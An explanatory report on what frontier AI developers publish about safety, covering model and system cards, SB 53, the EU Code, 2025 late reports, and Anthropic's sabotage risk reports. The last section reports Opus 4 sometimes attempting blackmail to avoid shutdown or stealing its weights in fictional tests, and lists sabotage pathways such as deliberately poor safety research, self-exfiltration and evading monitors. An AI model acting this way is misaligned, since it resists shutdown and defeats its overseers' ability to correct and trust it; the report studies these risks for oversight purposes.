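# What AI developers publish about safety when they release a model, and how much of it is required

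## Required, promised and optional safety documents

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. When they release a model, they often publish safety information too, such as test results, a description of the safeguards, or an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. These documents go by several names and run from a page or two to more than a hundred. California and the European Union now require some of them by law. Developers publish others because they promised in writing to do so, and still others because they choose to.

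### The documents

The model card is the oldest of these documents. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed it as a one- to two-page record to accompany any trained machine-learning model. Their template has nine sections covering, among other things, the model's version, intended uses, data, measured performance and ethical caveats. They wanted results broken down by groups of people, and by combinations of characteristics such as age and sex, because a good average can hide a group for which the model fails. One of their two sample cards describes a model that detects smiling faces in photographs. They intended the cards for engineers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a model, policymakers, and people affected by its outputs.

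That format suits a narrow system, such as a smile detector, better than a general one that can write software and answer questions about virology. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standard reporting of test results, criticises the format for having no dedicated place for safety evaluations and risk assessments.

Several large developers therefore publish a longer document, the system card, which also reports safety tests, safeguards and the reasons for releasing the model. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the software company Red Hat, compares a model to an engine and argues that a system card should describe the whole car. Its examples include OpenAI's card for GPT-5, which covers the model's capabilities and limits, safety tests before and after deployment, and evaluations by the outside organisations METR and Apollo. Businesses that want to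 build on a model read such cards, as do researchers and journalists who want to check the developer's claims. However, a document's title does not reliably show what it contains. Google calls its documents for Gemini model cards, Microsoft's "Transparency Notes" serve much the same purpose as system cards, and Meta has a library of 22 system cards that explain to ordinary users how, for example, Facebook and Instagram rank what they see.

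A safety framework is a company's standing policy rather than a document about one model. It sets out which severe risks the company looks for, what level of capability would worry it, and what safeguards it would then apply. In November 2025, the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) listed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all dated between April and September of that year. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, covers models that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For such models, the company plans automatic filters on conversations, controls on which trusted users may bypass them, and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A framework's most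 important readers are the company's own staff, who have to carry it out, but regulators and rival developers also read it.

In a risk report, a developer weighs what its models can do, how they behave and how well the safeguards hold, and then states an overall level of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rates the risk of sabotage by its own models as "very low but not negligible". It rates the risk of their helping with novel chemical and biological weapons as low, "but with substantial uncertainty". The report covers the company's models together, including those it runs only internally, whereas a system card accompanies a single release. The report's readers include directors and employees, some of whom see passages that the public version omits.

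### Grounds for publication

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The EU's requirements are less direct. Its AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic). The European Commission says providers can comply by relying on the Safety and Security chapter of a Code of Practice, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) adds that they can show compliance by other means. Signing the Code is therefore voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

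Developers can also have a legal duty to report to a regulator without having to tell the public. Signatories to the chapter, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, give the Commission's AI Office a full Model Report, redacted only where national security law requires it. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Signatories also commit to publishing summarised versions "as necessary". The AI Office may therefore have a far more detailed report than any customer, journalist or independent researcher.

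A developer's own framework can also require it to publish. Anthropic issues Risk Reports because its Responsible Scaling Policy calls for one every three to six months.

A company can also make a public promise outside its framework. Anthropic (2026) recorded an example on February 10, on the web page where it logs changes to its RSP. Under the version then in force, Anthropic had to make a written case about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer never intended, once a model crossed a certain threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed that threshold. It still published a sabotage risk report, because when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 it had promised to write one for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable.

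Some safety disclosures are optional. The RSP allows Anthropic to add other models to a Risk Report without expanding its commitments. California's legislature encourages developers to disclose more than the statute requires, but expressly does not require them to.

### What "mandated" can mean

The word "mandated" is hard to apply when a requirement comes from a developer's own framework. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) voluntary, but the policy commits the company to publishing certain documents, and employees can report suspected breaches. The company chose this obligation and can replace it with another. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body within Anthropic's structure. Between February and July 2026, the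 company put five versions into effect.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days later than the three-month interval in its policy allowed. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months, which the company said would avoid rushed and lower-quality testing. The explanation is plausible, and Anthropic reported the lapse itself, but it also had the power to change the deadline it had missed.

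The February 2026 rewrite went much further. The first RSP, published in 2023, committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to the research centre GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic declines to commit to the recommendations on its own. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay in narrower circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over all competitors. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making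 important decisions. Those people had no obvious way to hold Anthropic to the old text.

SB 53 lets California enforce safety policies that companies write themselves. Section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The law leaves most of the substance to the developer and, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. A commitment stays enforceable until the developer amends it, and for a material amendment the developer need only publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

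On December 19, 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53, California's AI safety law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said that its new Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) would cover SB 53 and other regulation, while the RSP would remain its voluntary safety policy. In the same announcement, it welcomed the law because developers could no longer abandon such commitments "quietly". Two months later, Anthropic rewrote the RSP, publicly and with reasons, but by its own distinction between the two documents, California had never held it to the RSP. Risk Reports are therefore "mandated" by company policy, and a reader who takes the word to mean "required by law" will overestimate the protection.

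### Four questions to ask of any document

It is safer to avoid the word and put four questions to each document:

1. Which text requires it?
2. Which parts exceed that text?
3. When was it due?
4. What follows if it is missing?

A claim that a safety document was required or promised should name the statute, the dated version of a policy or the particular announcement, because a company may have changed its policy between two releases. Judging whether a developer did more than it was required to do or had promised takes a close reading of the wording. For example, by Anthropic's own account, it promised at the launch of Opus 4.5 to write sabotage risk reports, so by publishing one it arguably did slightly more than it had promised.

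The consequences of noncompliance vary most of all. In California, the Attorney General can bring a civil action, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In the EU, the duties applied to new models from August 2, 2025, but the Commission was not due to begin enforcing them until a year later. A breach of the RSP alone leads to an internal investigation and, if it involves a material safety risk, prompt notice to the board; Anthropic says only that it "may" tell the public. A company that breaks a promise made outside any framework usually faces only embarrassment. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which would probably cover a sincere promise that a company later dropped.

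One document can contain required, promised and optional material. Suppose Larkfield, a fictional company large enough to be subject to all of SB 53's requirements, releases a model with a three-chapter system card.

| Part of the card | Which text requires it? | What exceeds that text? | When was it due? | What follows if it is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter 1: intended uses and a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | SB 53 | Nothing | At or before release | The Attorney General can sue |
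| Chapter 2: full results of tests for help with cyberattacks | Larkfield's framework, which promises full results for every model | One additional test, which the framework does not list | At release, under the framework | An internal inquiry; also a lawsuit, if Larkfield adopted this framework to comply with SB 53 |
| Chapter 3, first half: a report on sabotage risk | A promise that the chief executive made at the previous launch | Comments from an outside reviewer | She named no date | Bad press |
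| Chapter 3, second half: a study of how often the model flatters users | None | All of it | Never | Nothing |

Larkfield may lawfully publish all this in one document, since SB 53 allows a developer to include the required information in a larger document such as a system card. But the chapters look alike, and a reader cannot tell from the card alone which of them will appear again with the next model. Larkfield could leave out the flattery study next time without breaking any commitment, but leaving out the cyberattack results would breach its framework unless it amended the framework first. A card's length is therefore weak evidence of compliance, since a long card can lack the one summary that the law requires and a short one can meet all of its developer's obligations.

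### Why the date matters

Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards partly because researchers had found systematic errors in commercial products, such as face-recognition software, only after companies had put the products into use and the people affected had spoken up. If a report appears with the release, a business can compare the model with its rivals before building on it, and a researcher can challenge a weak test while the developer is still answering questions about the launch. If the report comes weeks later, customers have already made their choices without it, though it may still help establish whether the developer acted responsibly.

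The rules differ on when these documents are due. SB 53 requires developers to publish the transparency report before or when they deploy a model. Signatories of the European Code must give the AI Office their Model Report by the time they place the model on the market, but they may take up to 15 business days longer if the Office considers them to be acting in good faith and they submit an interim report without delay. Anthropic schedules its Risk Reports by calendar date rather than with each model release, and each may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. The company also commits to publishing a separate analysis for any newly deployed model that it judges significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly.

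Delaying publication can have benefits. Anthropic says it aims to make its Risk Reports more thorough than its system cards, and it expects that having up to 30 days to publish them will help, because staff will not have to incorporate very recent changes at short notice. External reviewers also need time. When the RSP calls for an external review, Anthropic asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving the report, so the public may have only the company's own account for the first few weeks.

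## 2019 to 2025: from model cards to broken promises

Large AI developers were publishing safety documents with their new models years before any law required it. The practice began as an academic proposal, and in 2023 and 2024 companies promised governments to continue it. In 2025, several released models whose safety documents were late, thin or missing. How serious those lapses were depends on the exact wording of the promises.

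### From the model card to the system card

Mitchell and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, presented the model card at a conference in Atlanta in January 2019. They took the idea partly from older industries. Makers of electronic components issue datasheets that show how a part performs under different test conditions. In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration required companies to break down clinical trial results by categories such as age, race and gender. Machine learning had no standard stress tests and no standard form for reporting results.

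Like the datasheet and unlike the drug rule, the proposal was voluntary. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that developers would write cards anyway, to help customers choose the model that suited them best. Developers could adapt the sections, keep proprietary training techniques secret, and give only minimal information about training data where more was impossible. The format spread widely on these terms. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model.

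In March 2023, OpenAI attached what it called a system card to the technical report on GPT-4, then its most capable model. While a model card for a smile detector mainly shows for whom the detector fails, the GPT-4 card also addressed harm that people might do with a model that works well. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the card covers risks including bias, disinformation, privacy, cybersecurity, proliferation and users' over-reliance on the model. It also describes what OpenAI did about them before release, such as asking experts in various fields to try to make the model misbehave, known as red-teaming or adversarial testing.

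In other respects, OpenAI disclosed less than Mitchell and colleagues had asked for. It withheld the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power it used, the make-up of the training data and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety, and said it would share further technical details with outside parties who could advise it on how much to reveal. The system card was an advance in reporting on danger, but OpenAI alone decided what it included.

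### What seven companies promised the White House

On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O'Brien, describes the commitments as notable for explicitly targeting frontier models.

The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies undertook to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include:

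- the safety evaluations that the company carried out, including those for dangerous capabilities as far as it is responsible to publish them;
- significant limits in performance that affect how people should use the model;
- the model's effects on societal risks such as bias;
- the results of adversarial testing to judge whether the model was fit for release.

The pledge covered only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and its examples of that frontier included GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. "Current" could mean July 2023, in which case the pledge covers almost every flagship model since, or it could mean the day of each release, in which case a company owes no report on a strong new model if a rival has already released a stronger one.

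The companies set no date for the reports. The closest thing to a deadline is in the introduction, where the White House wrote that companies must establish that a product is safe before they release it, which includes testing it and publishing the results. This could fairly be read as requiring publication by launch day, but the numbered commitment contains no such condition. The commitments also didn't settle who would hold the companies accountable, as the American broadcaster PBS pointed out at the time.

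### What sixteen companies promised at Seoul

The following May, the British and South Korean governments held an AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the summit, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The companies included all seven White House signatories, as well as xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. The commitments apply to general-purpose models and systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

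The text, of which the policy archive AGORA keeps a copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), deals with publication in several places. In the opening section, the companies affirm that they will follow current best practices, one of which is to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". Safety test results do not appear in that clause. Three numbered paragraphs also matter:

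- **Paragraph I:** companies assess the risks of a model before deploying it, and consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate".
- **Paragraph VII:** companies are publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree that outweighs the benefit to society.
- **Paragraph VIII:** companies explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing risks.

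None of these passages sets a deadline, and the companies themselves judge what is appropriate and when a commercial secret outweighs the public benefit. The only duty with a deadline was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025, so it was possible to check who had complied. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025, ten of them from the original sixteen. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral and Zhipu among the signatories without one, and xAI had published only a draft. Nobody could have compiled a similar list of overdue release reports, because those reports had no deadline.

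### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and claimed that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published no safety document. Google had helped invent the model card, but according to the technology news site Techsoma, its most recent one was for Gemini 1.5 Pro and was more than a year old.

The company's explanation changed over the following weeks. On April 2, a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). A day later, according to TIME, Google's head of product for Gemini said the model was an "experimental" release, offered in a limited way to gather feedback, and that a model card would follow at the production launch. But days earlier, Google had opened the model to all of its free users,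 who number in the hundreds of millions.

Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after release, on April 16. It was six pages long by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's, with only a brief section on safety tests. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called it "meager". He suspected that Google either had not finished its safety testing or had a new policy of holding back results until a model reached all users, according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had reneged on its commitments, and that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family".

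On April 28, Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that gave results for specific evaluations. It concluded that the model had made significant, though not yet dangerous, progress in areas including hacking. It mentioned outside testers but did not name them. A longer report followed in late June.

The complaint that drew the most attention was PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which came on August 29. In it, British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind, where Hassabis is chief executive, of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". The campaign group lists 63 signatories, including a former defence secretary and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, though press reports gave the number as 60. The signatories relied mainly on paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed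 once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to state for each release which outside bodies tested it and when.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a statement in which Google said its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. Google also named three other testers to TIME, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but told the magazine that AISI had received the model only after the public release. The statement addressed the suspicion that no outsider had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, but did not address the request for a timetable.

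### Four other releases

Google was not the only company to draw criticism that year. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) describes one of the other cases. PauseAI UK's director told TIME that his group had singled out Google partly because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

| Release | Date | Safety document | Company's explanation | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
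| OpenAI's deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports | February 2025 | Published 22 days after release | It had done "rigorous safety testing" | TIME |
| Meta's Llama 4 | Early April 2025 | A model card about as brief as Google's first one | None reported | Kahn and Nolan |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | None | It is "not a frontier model" | TechCrunch |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | None by August 29 | None reported | TIME |

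### How the explanations compare with the promises

Google's "experimental" label is the weakest of these explanations. The White House signatories promised reports on public releases, with no exception for trial versions, and a model that anyone can use free of charge is publicly released. Judging by the benchmark results Google reported, Gemini 2.5 Pro was also powerful enough to be covered by the pledge. The Seoul text doesn't define "deploying", so Google could argue that deployment begins only with the production launch. That argument would be reasonable for a trial with a few thousand volunteers, but not for a product open to hundreds of millions of people.

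Google did not necessarily break every promise its critics cited. Paragraph I of the Seoul text is about assessing risks before deployment, which a company can do thoroughly even if it publishes late, and Google says it did so internally. In its background note *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, PauseAI accused Google of violating only the "spirit" of paragraph I. AISI's late access is arguably more troubling than the late card, because a government institute that receives a model after the public does cannot influence the decision to release it. But Google had promised to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and it could decide when they were.

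The case under paragraph VIII is stronger. In April, Google did not answer when reporters asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. According to PauseAI, none of the technical reports that Google published up to June named the outside testers or disclosed whether governments had taken part. Google gave the names to a magazine five months after release, and only when the lawmakers' letter was about to appear. Google could argue that paragraph VIII calls for a general account of how outsiders take part, not a list for each model. The wording permits that reading, but it is hard to reconcile with declining to answer a direct question about outside testing.

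OpenAI's defence of GPT-4.1 fits the wording much better. Both sets of commitments cover only frontier models, and the company argued that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. The White House text compares a new model with those already released, and OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini two days after GPT-4.1. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was already out and, if Google's claims were right, probably ahead of GPT-4.1. The defence fails only if the White House text means the frontier as it stood in July 2023. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as better than GPT-4o at several tasks, saying that human graders preferred its websites 80% of the time, and GPT-4o was itself a successor to GPT-4.

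Even if OpenAI has a good defence on the wording, outsiders still knew too little about GPT-4.1's risks. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o had found certain risks, though below the level at which the company would have withheld the model. As Kahn and Nolan noted, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the more capable GPT-4.1 had crossed that level. OpenAI did publish a safety report on o3 and o4-mini, and if those stronger models were safe enough to release, GPT-4.1 is unlikely to give an attacker much new help. But that is little evidence of how reliably GPT-4.1 refuses harmful requests, which depends on its own training. OpenAI seems to have accepted part of this point. When it later brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, its head of safety systems said the model's safety considerations were substantial but different from those of frontier models, according to the summary in Briefly's *OpenAI brings its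 GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. The company also launched a Safety Evaluations Hub and said it would publish internal test results more often.

Neither Google's nor OpenAI's commitments include a deadline, so on a strict reading their late documents did not break them. The same would be true after a delay of 22 days, six months or two years. But most people who hear a promise to report on every major release will assume that the report comes out at about the same time as the model, as OpenAI's did with GPT-4. If Google needed longer, it could have promised a report within two months of each release, which would have given its staff time for careful work and everyone else a date to check. Google's plan to publish a full report "once per model family" also fits poorly with the White House pledge, which covers each significant release. Bankston warned that versions adapted for a purpose such as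 coding can behave very differently from the original model.

Meta's case concerns the content of its Llama 4 model card. The White House list specifies what a report should include but sets no minimum number of tests or level of detail, so a company could address each item in a few sentences. Critics called the card inadequate, but they had no agreed standard to measure it against.

xAI had made the fewest promises. It never joined the original White House pledge, and the Seoul clause on public reporting requires less than some press accounts suggested. Nolan, for example, wrote that signatories had promised to "publicly report" both capabilities and risk assessments. The clause itself covers capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, while openness about risk assessments comes under paragraph VII, with its exceptions for security and commercial secrets. xAI could therefore have met its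 obligations with a fairly modest document. If Grok 4 was a frontier model, publishing no safety report at all for at least four weeks is difficult to square with paragraph VII, unless xAI believed that everything it knew about the model's risks fell under those exceptions.

### Nobody to enforce the promises

Stricter wording would have helped only if someone had the power to enforce it. Journalists, a think-tank adviser and a campaign group checked whether companies kept their commitments, and PauseAI's volunteers emailed their MPs to ask them to sign the letter. Outside researchers also began to score companies against their commitments, but a poor score carries no penalty.

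By then, the governments that had collected the promises were less interested in enforcing them. In the United States, the Trump administration had rescinded a Biden-era executive order on AI, and Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that "pro-growth AI policies" should come before safety, as Nolan and Kahn reported. Peter Kyle, later Britain's technology secretary, said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025, according to TIME, the British government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI while it tried to align itself with the Trump administration.

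Even a determined regulator would have struggled to enforce these texts, which set no deadline for Google's card, no minimum length or required tests for Meta's, and no benchmark for deciding whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model. Bankston concluded that lawmakers would have to write transparency requirements "that the companies can't shirk", and PauseAI UK's director called for "real regulation" in place of pledges. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed a month after the lawmakers' letter, made the day of release the deadline.

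## October 2025 to February 2026: Anthropic's sabotage risk reports

In October 2025, Anthropic published a long safety report that it had no obligation to write. The report covered the risk of sabotage, in which an AI model, acting on its own, undermines its users' work in ways that later contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic published another sabotage report in February 2026, having by then promised to write one.

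### Why the pilot report was optional

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP took effect in May 2025. One of its capability thresholds, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. A model that could do this would probably work inside an AI company with little supervision, where it could tamper with safety research or the training of later models.

Once a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic had to develop an "affirmative case" that identified "the most immediate and relevant risks from models pursuing misaligned goals" and explained how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels (quoted in Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*).

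Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025, had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2025) therefore described its report on that model as "not currently load-bearing" under the RSP, meaning that the company's compliance with the policy did not depend on it. No rule required the report or set a due date for it. Bowman and colleagues wrote it to practise making such a case before one became compulsory, to find gaps in the company's current safeguards, and to try out a process for internal and external review. They knew of no other frontier developer that had published a complete case of this kind.

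Anthropic called it a risk report because it described the risk as they found it and did not claim that they had reduced it to a level fixed in advance. Samuel Bowman, the lead author, gave another reason in a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025). He said that in many other fields a "safety case" implies rigorous methods and decades of statistics, and that AI safety was "not there yet". The 60-page report took about six months, and most of the later work was asking hundreds of people who would notice if a model misbehaved, whom they would tell, and how fast anyone would respond.

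### The pilot's argument

The report covers only harm that comes mainly from a model's own actions. It excludes people's deliberate misuse of models and lesser faults such as flattering users. It focuses on models working inside Anthropic because the company's staff are the first to give them powerful tools and because sabotage there could affect later AI systems.

The team had first hoped to make three arguments, each sufficient by itself: that the model was incapable of serious sabotage, that it was not inclined to attempt any, and that Anthropic would catch it if it tried. According to Bowman, none of them quite worked. Without monitoring, current models can already "do a lot of quite scary things". The evidence about their inclinations was good, but it could not rule out a rare conversation in which something strange made a model act out of character. And no frontier developer had all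 the infrastructure it would need to be sure of catching a model that attempted sabotage.

Anthropic instead combined three more modest claims about Opus 4.

**Claim 1: Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks.** It often made clear errors when it worked alone for more than tens of minutes. It also sometimes got two-digit sums wrong or called software functions that did not exist. Anthropic thought the model was very unlikely to be faking this weakness, because it had been trained hard to be reliable and its performance fitted a gradual trend across earlier models.

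**Claim 2: Opus 4 cannot reliably hide what it is doing on complex tasks.** In one test, SHADE-Arena, a model gets an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, and must complete the harmful one without a monitor noticing. When Opus 4 wrote out its reasoning at length before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the secret task. Anthropic admitted that it was not highly confident it had drawn out the model's best performance.

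**Claim 3: Opus 4 is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.** Anthropic had run well over a dozen kinds of test before release, and its staff had spent hundreds of hours probing the model. In extreme fictional scenarios, Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail people about to shut it down, or to steal its own weights. But it nearly always described these actions openly, and Anthropic found no sign of a hidden aim connecting them.

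The report then applies these claims to nine "pathways", or ways sabotage could help bring about a later catastrophe. For each pathway, Anthropic estimated how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest step would be.

| What the model would do | How often it would have to misbehave | Difficulty | Reassurance from its apparent lack of dangerous goals |
|---|---|---|---|
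| Do safety research badly on purpose | High | Low | Strong |
| Sabotage a few important safety experiments | Low | High | Moderate |
| Plant security flaws for later models to exploit | Low | High | Moderate |
| Corrupt the training data of later models | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
| Leak Anthropic's confidential information | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Copy itself to an outside server and keep running | Low | High | Moderate |
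| Run unmonitored on Anthropic's own computers | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| Sabotage research at another AI developer | Varies | Varies | Moderate |
| Skew the information that reaches government leaders | High | Moderate | Strong |

A plan that takes hundreds of harmful acts in unconnected conversations needs a goal that persists between them, which is unlikely given Claim 3. A plan that takes a very difficult act is likely to fail or leave evidence, given Claims 1 and 2. The argument is weakest for harm that a model could easily do in a single act, and leaking is the clearest example. Anthropic ran a small test in which Opus 4 came across documents that exposed serious wrongdoing at a fictional AI company. The model leaked nothing in 11 scenarios, each run ten times. Anthropic still rated leaks as the pathway it was least able to rule out, though also the one furthest from causing a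 catastrophe directly. Leaks count as a catastrophic risk only under Anthropic's stated assumption that its success makes the world safer.

The rest of the case consists of safeguards, including reports from staff who notice odd behaviour, automated checks on much of the models' internal use, human review of code, and ordinary computer security. Anthropic called most of them preliminary or incomplete. But it argued that it did not have to catch every sabotage attempt, because a handful of clear cases could lead it to withdraw the model from important work.

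Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible". The team could not agree on a precise probability, so readers cannot tell whether "very low" means one in a thousand or one in a million. The conclusion covered Opus 4 and the similar Opus 4.1, but not the company's newest models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which were already on the market when the report came out on October 28. Both were better at recognising tests, and Sonnet 4.5 was also more capable. Opus 4 was about five months old by then, and the evidence came largely from before August 20.

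### The reviews of the pilot

Anthropic published two reviews with the report. One was by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, whose job is to challenge the company's safety arguments. The team had access to all the information the authors had, checked their facts, and reanalysed many of the results. According to Bowman, it disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion. These reviewers could probably judge claims about Anthropic's internal systems better than any outsider, but they worked for the company whose models they were assessing.

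The other review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), lists what METR received: the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from the tests of Opus 4's behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that the model had not crossed the threshold. METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and that employee's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's answers.

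METR agreed that the risk was very low and accepted Anthropic's conclusion on all nine pathways, but it only "mostly" agreed with Claims 2 and 3. It argued that hiding a bad motive may not be a complex task. A model might learn in training to keep quiet about such a motive, or to recognise a test, without reasoning about it in writing. Anthropic's monitors and tests would then reveal less than the company thought. METR considered this unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4, so the objection only slightly reduced its confidence.

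The review also uncovered a mistake. Anthropic's case relied partly on reading the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. If a developer penalises harmful thoughts in that text during training, the model may learn to leave them out, which makes the text a less reliable guide to its behaviour. Anthropic first told METR that it had done a negligible amount of such training. When METR asked for details, the company investigated and found that the amount may not have been negligible. Anthropic blamed "internal miscommunications", revised the report, and credited METR with speeding up changes to its training practices. This is good evidence that the review really tested the argument, and it shows that Anthropic's staff could be wrong about their own model until someone outside the company pressed them.

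Anthropic redacted text that might help people misuse its models or would reveal commercial secrets. Both review teams, and Anthropic's technical staff more broadly, could read the redacted text, and Anthropic asked both teams to comment on the cuts. METR found them small, clearly marked and reasonable. It considered only two material: an estimate of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor, and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a public note describing what it had withheld. For the computing estimates, the public had to rely on METR's review, which itself relied on Anthropic because METR could not directly verify the figures.

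### From an option to a promise

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, it promised to write sabotage risk reports for more capable models. It later explained that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, and that the assessments were more subjective than it liked. The promise made it less important to settle whether a model had crossed the threshold, because Anthropic would write a report either way. The new reports were to meet the RSP's requirements for models that had crossed it.

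The promise to write a report did not set a date or clearly require publication. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in the *Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic said that it had prepared a report and would publish it "shortly after the launch". It launched the model on February 5, 2026, and published the report on February 10, a gap of five days, compared with about five months previously.

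For the Opus 4.6 report, however, the outside review came after publication. METR began its official review of the pilot in August and published its review on the same day Anthropic published the report. It began reviewing the Opus 4.6 report on February 11, 2026, the day after publication, and METR (2026) released its findings on March 12. Customers could not read METR's assessment of Anthropic's argument until the model had been on the market for five weeks.

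### A harder case to make

Anthropic reached the same verdict on Opus 4.6, "very low but not negligible", by a different route. For Opus 4 it had leaned heavily on the model's incompetence. By contrast, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours, and its staff were using the model heavily for coding and for generating data. The new report therefore gives more weight to the argument that the model has no dangerous goals that it pursues consistently. It makes four claims:

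1. Anthropic's current training methods are unlikely to produce such goals.
2. The company looked for them in Opus 4.6 and found none.
3. The model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding them from that search.
4. Limits on its ability to reason secretly and carry out long plans make it very difficult for it to do ambitious harm under the existing safeguards.

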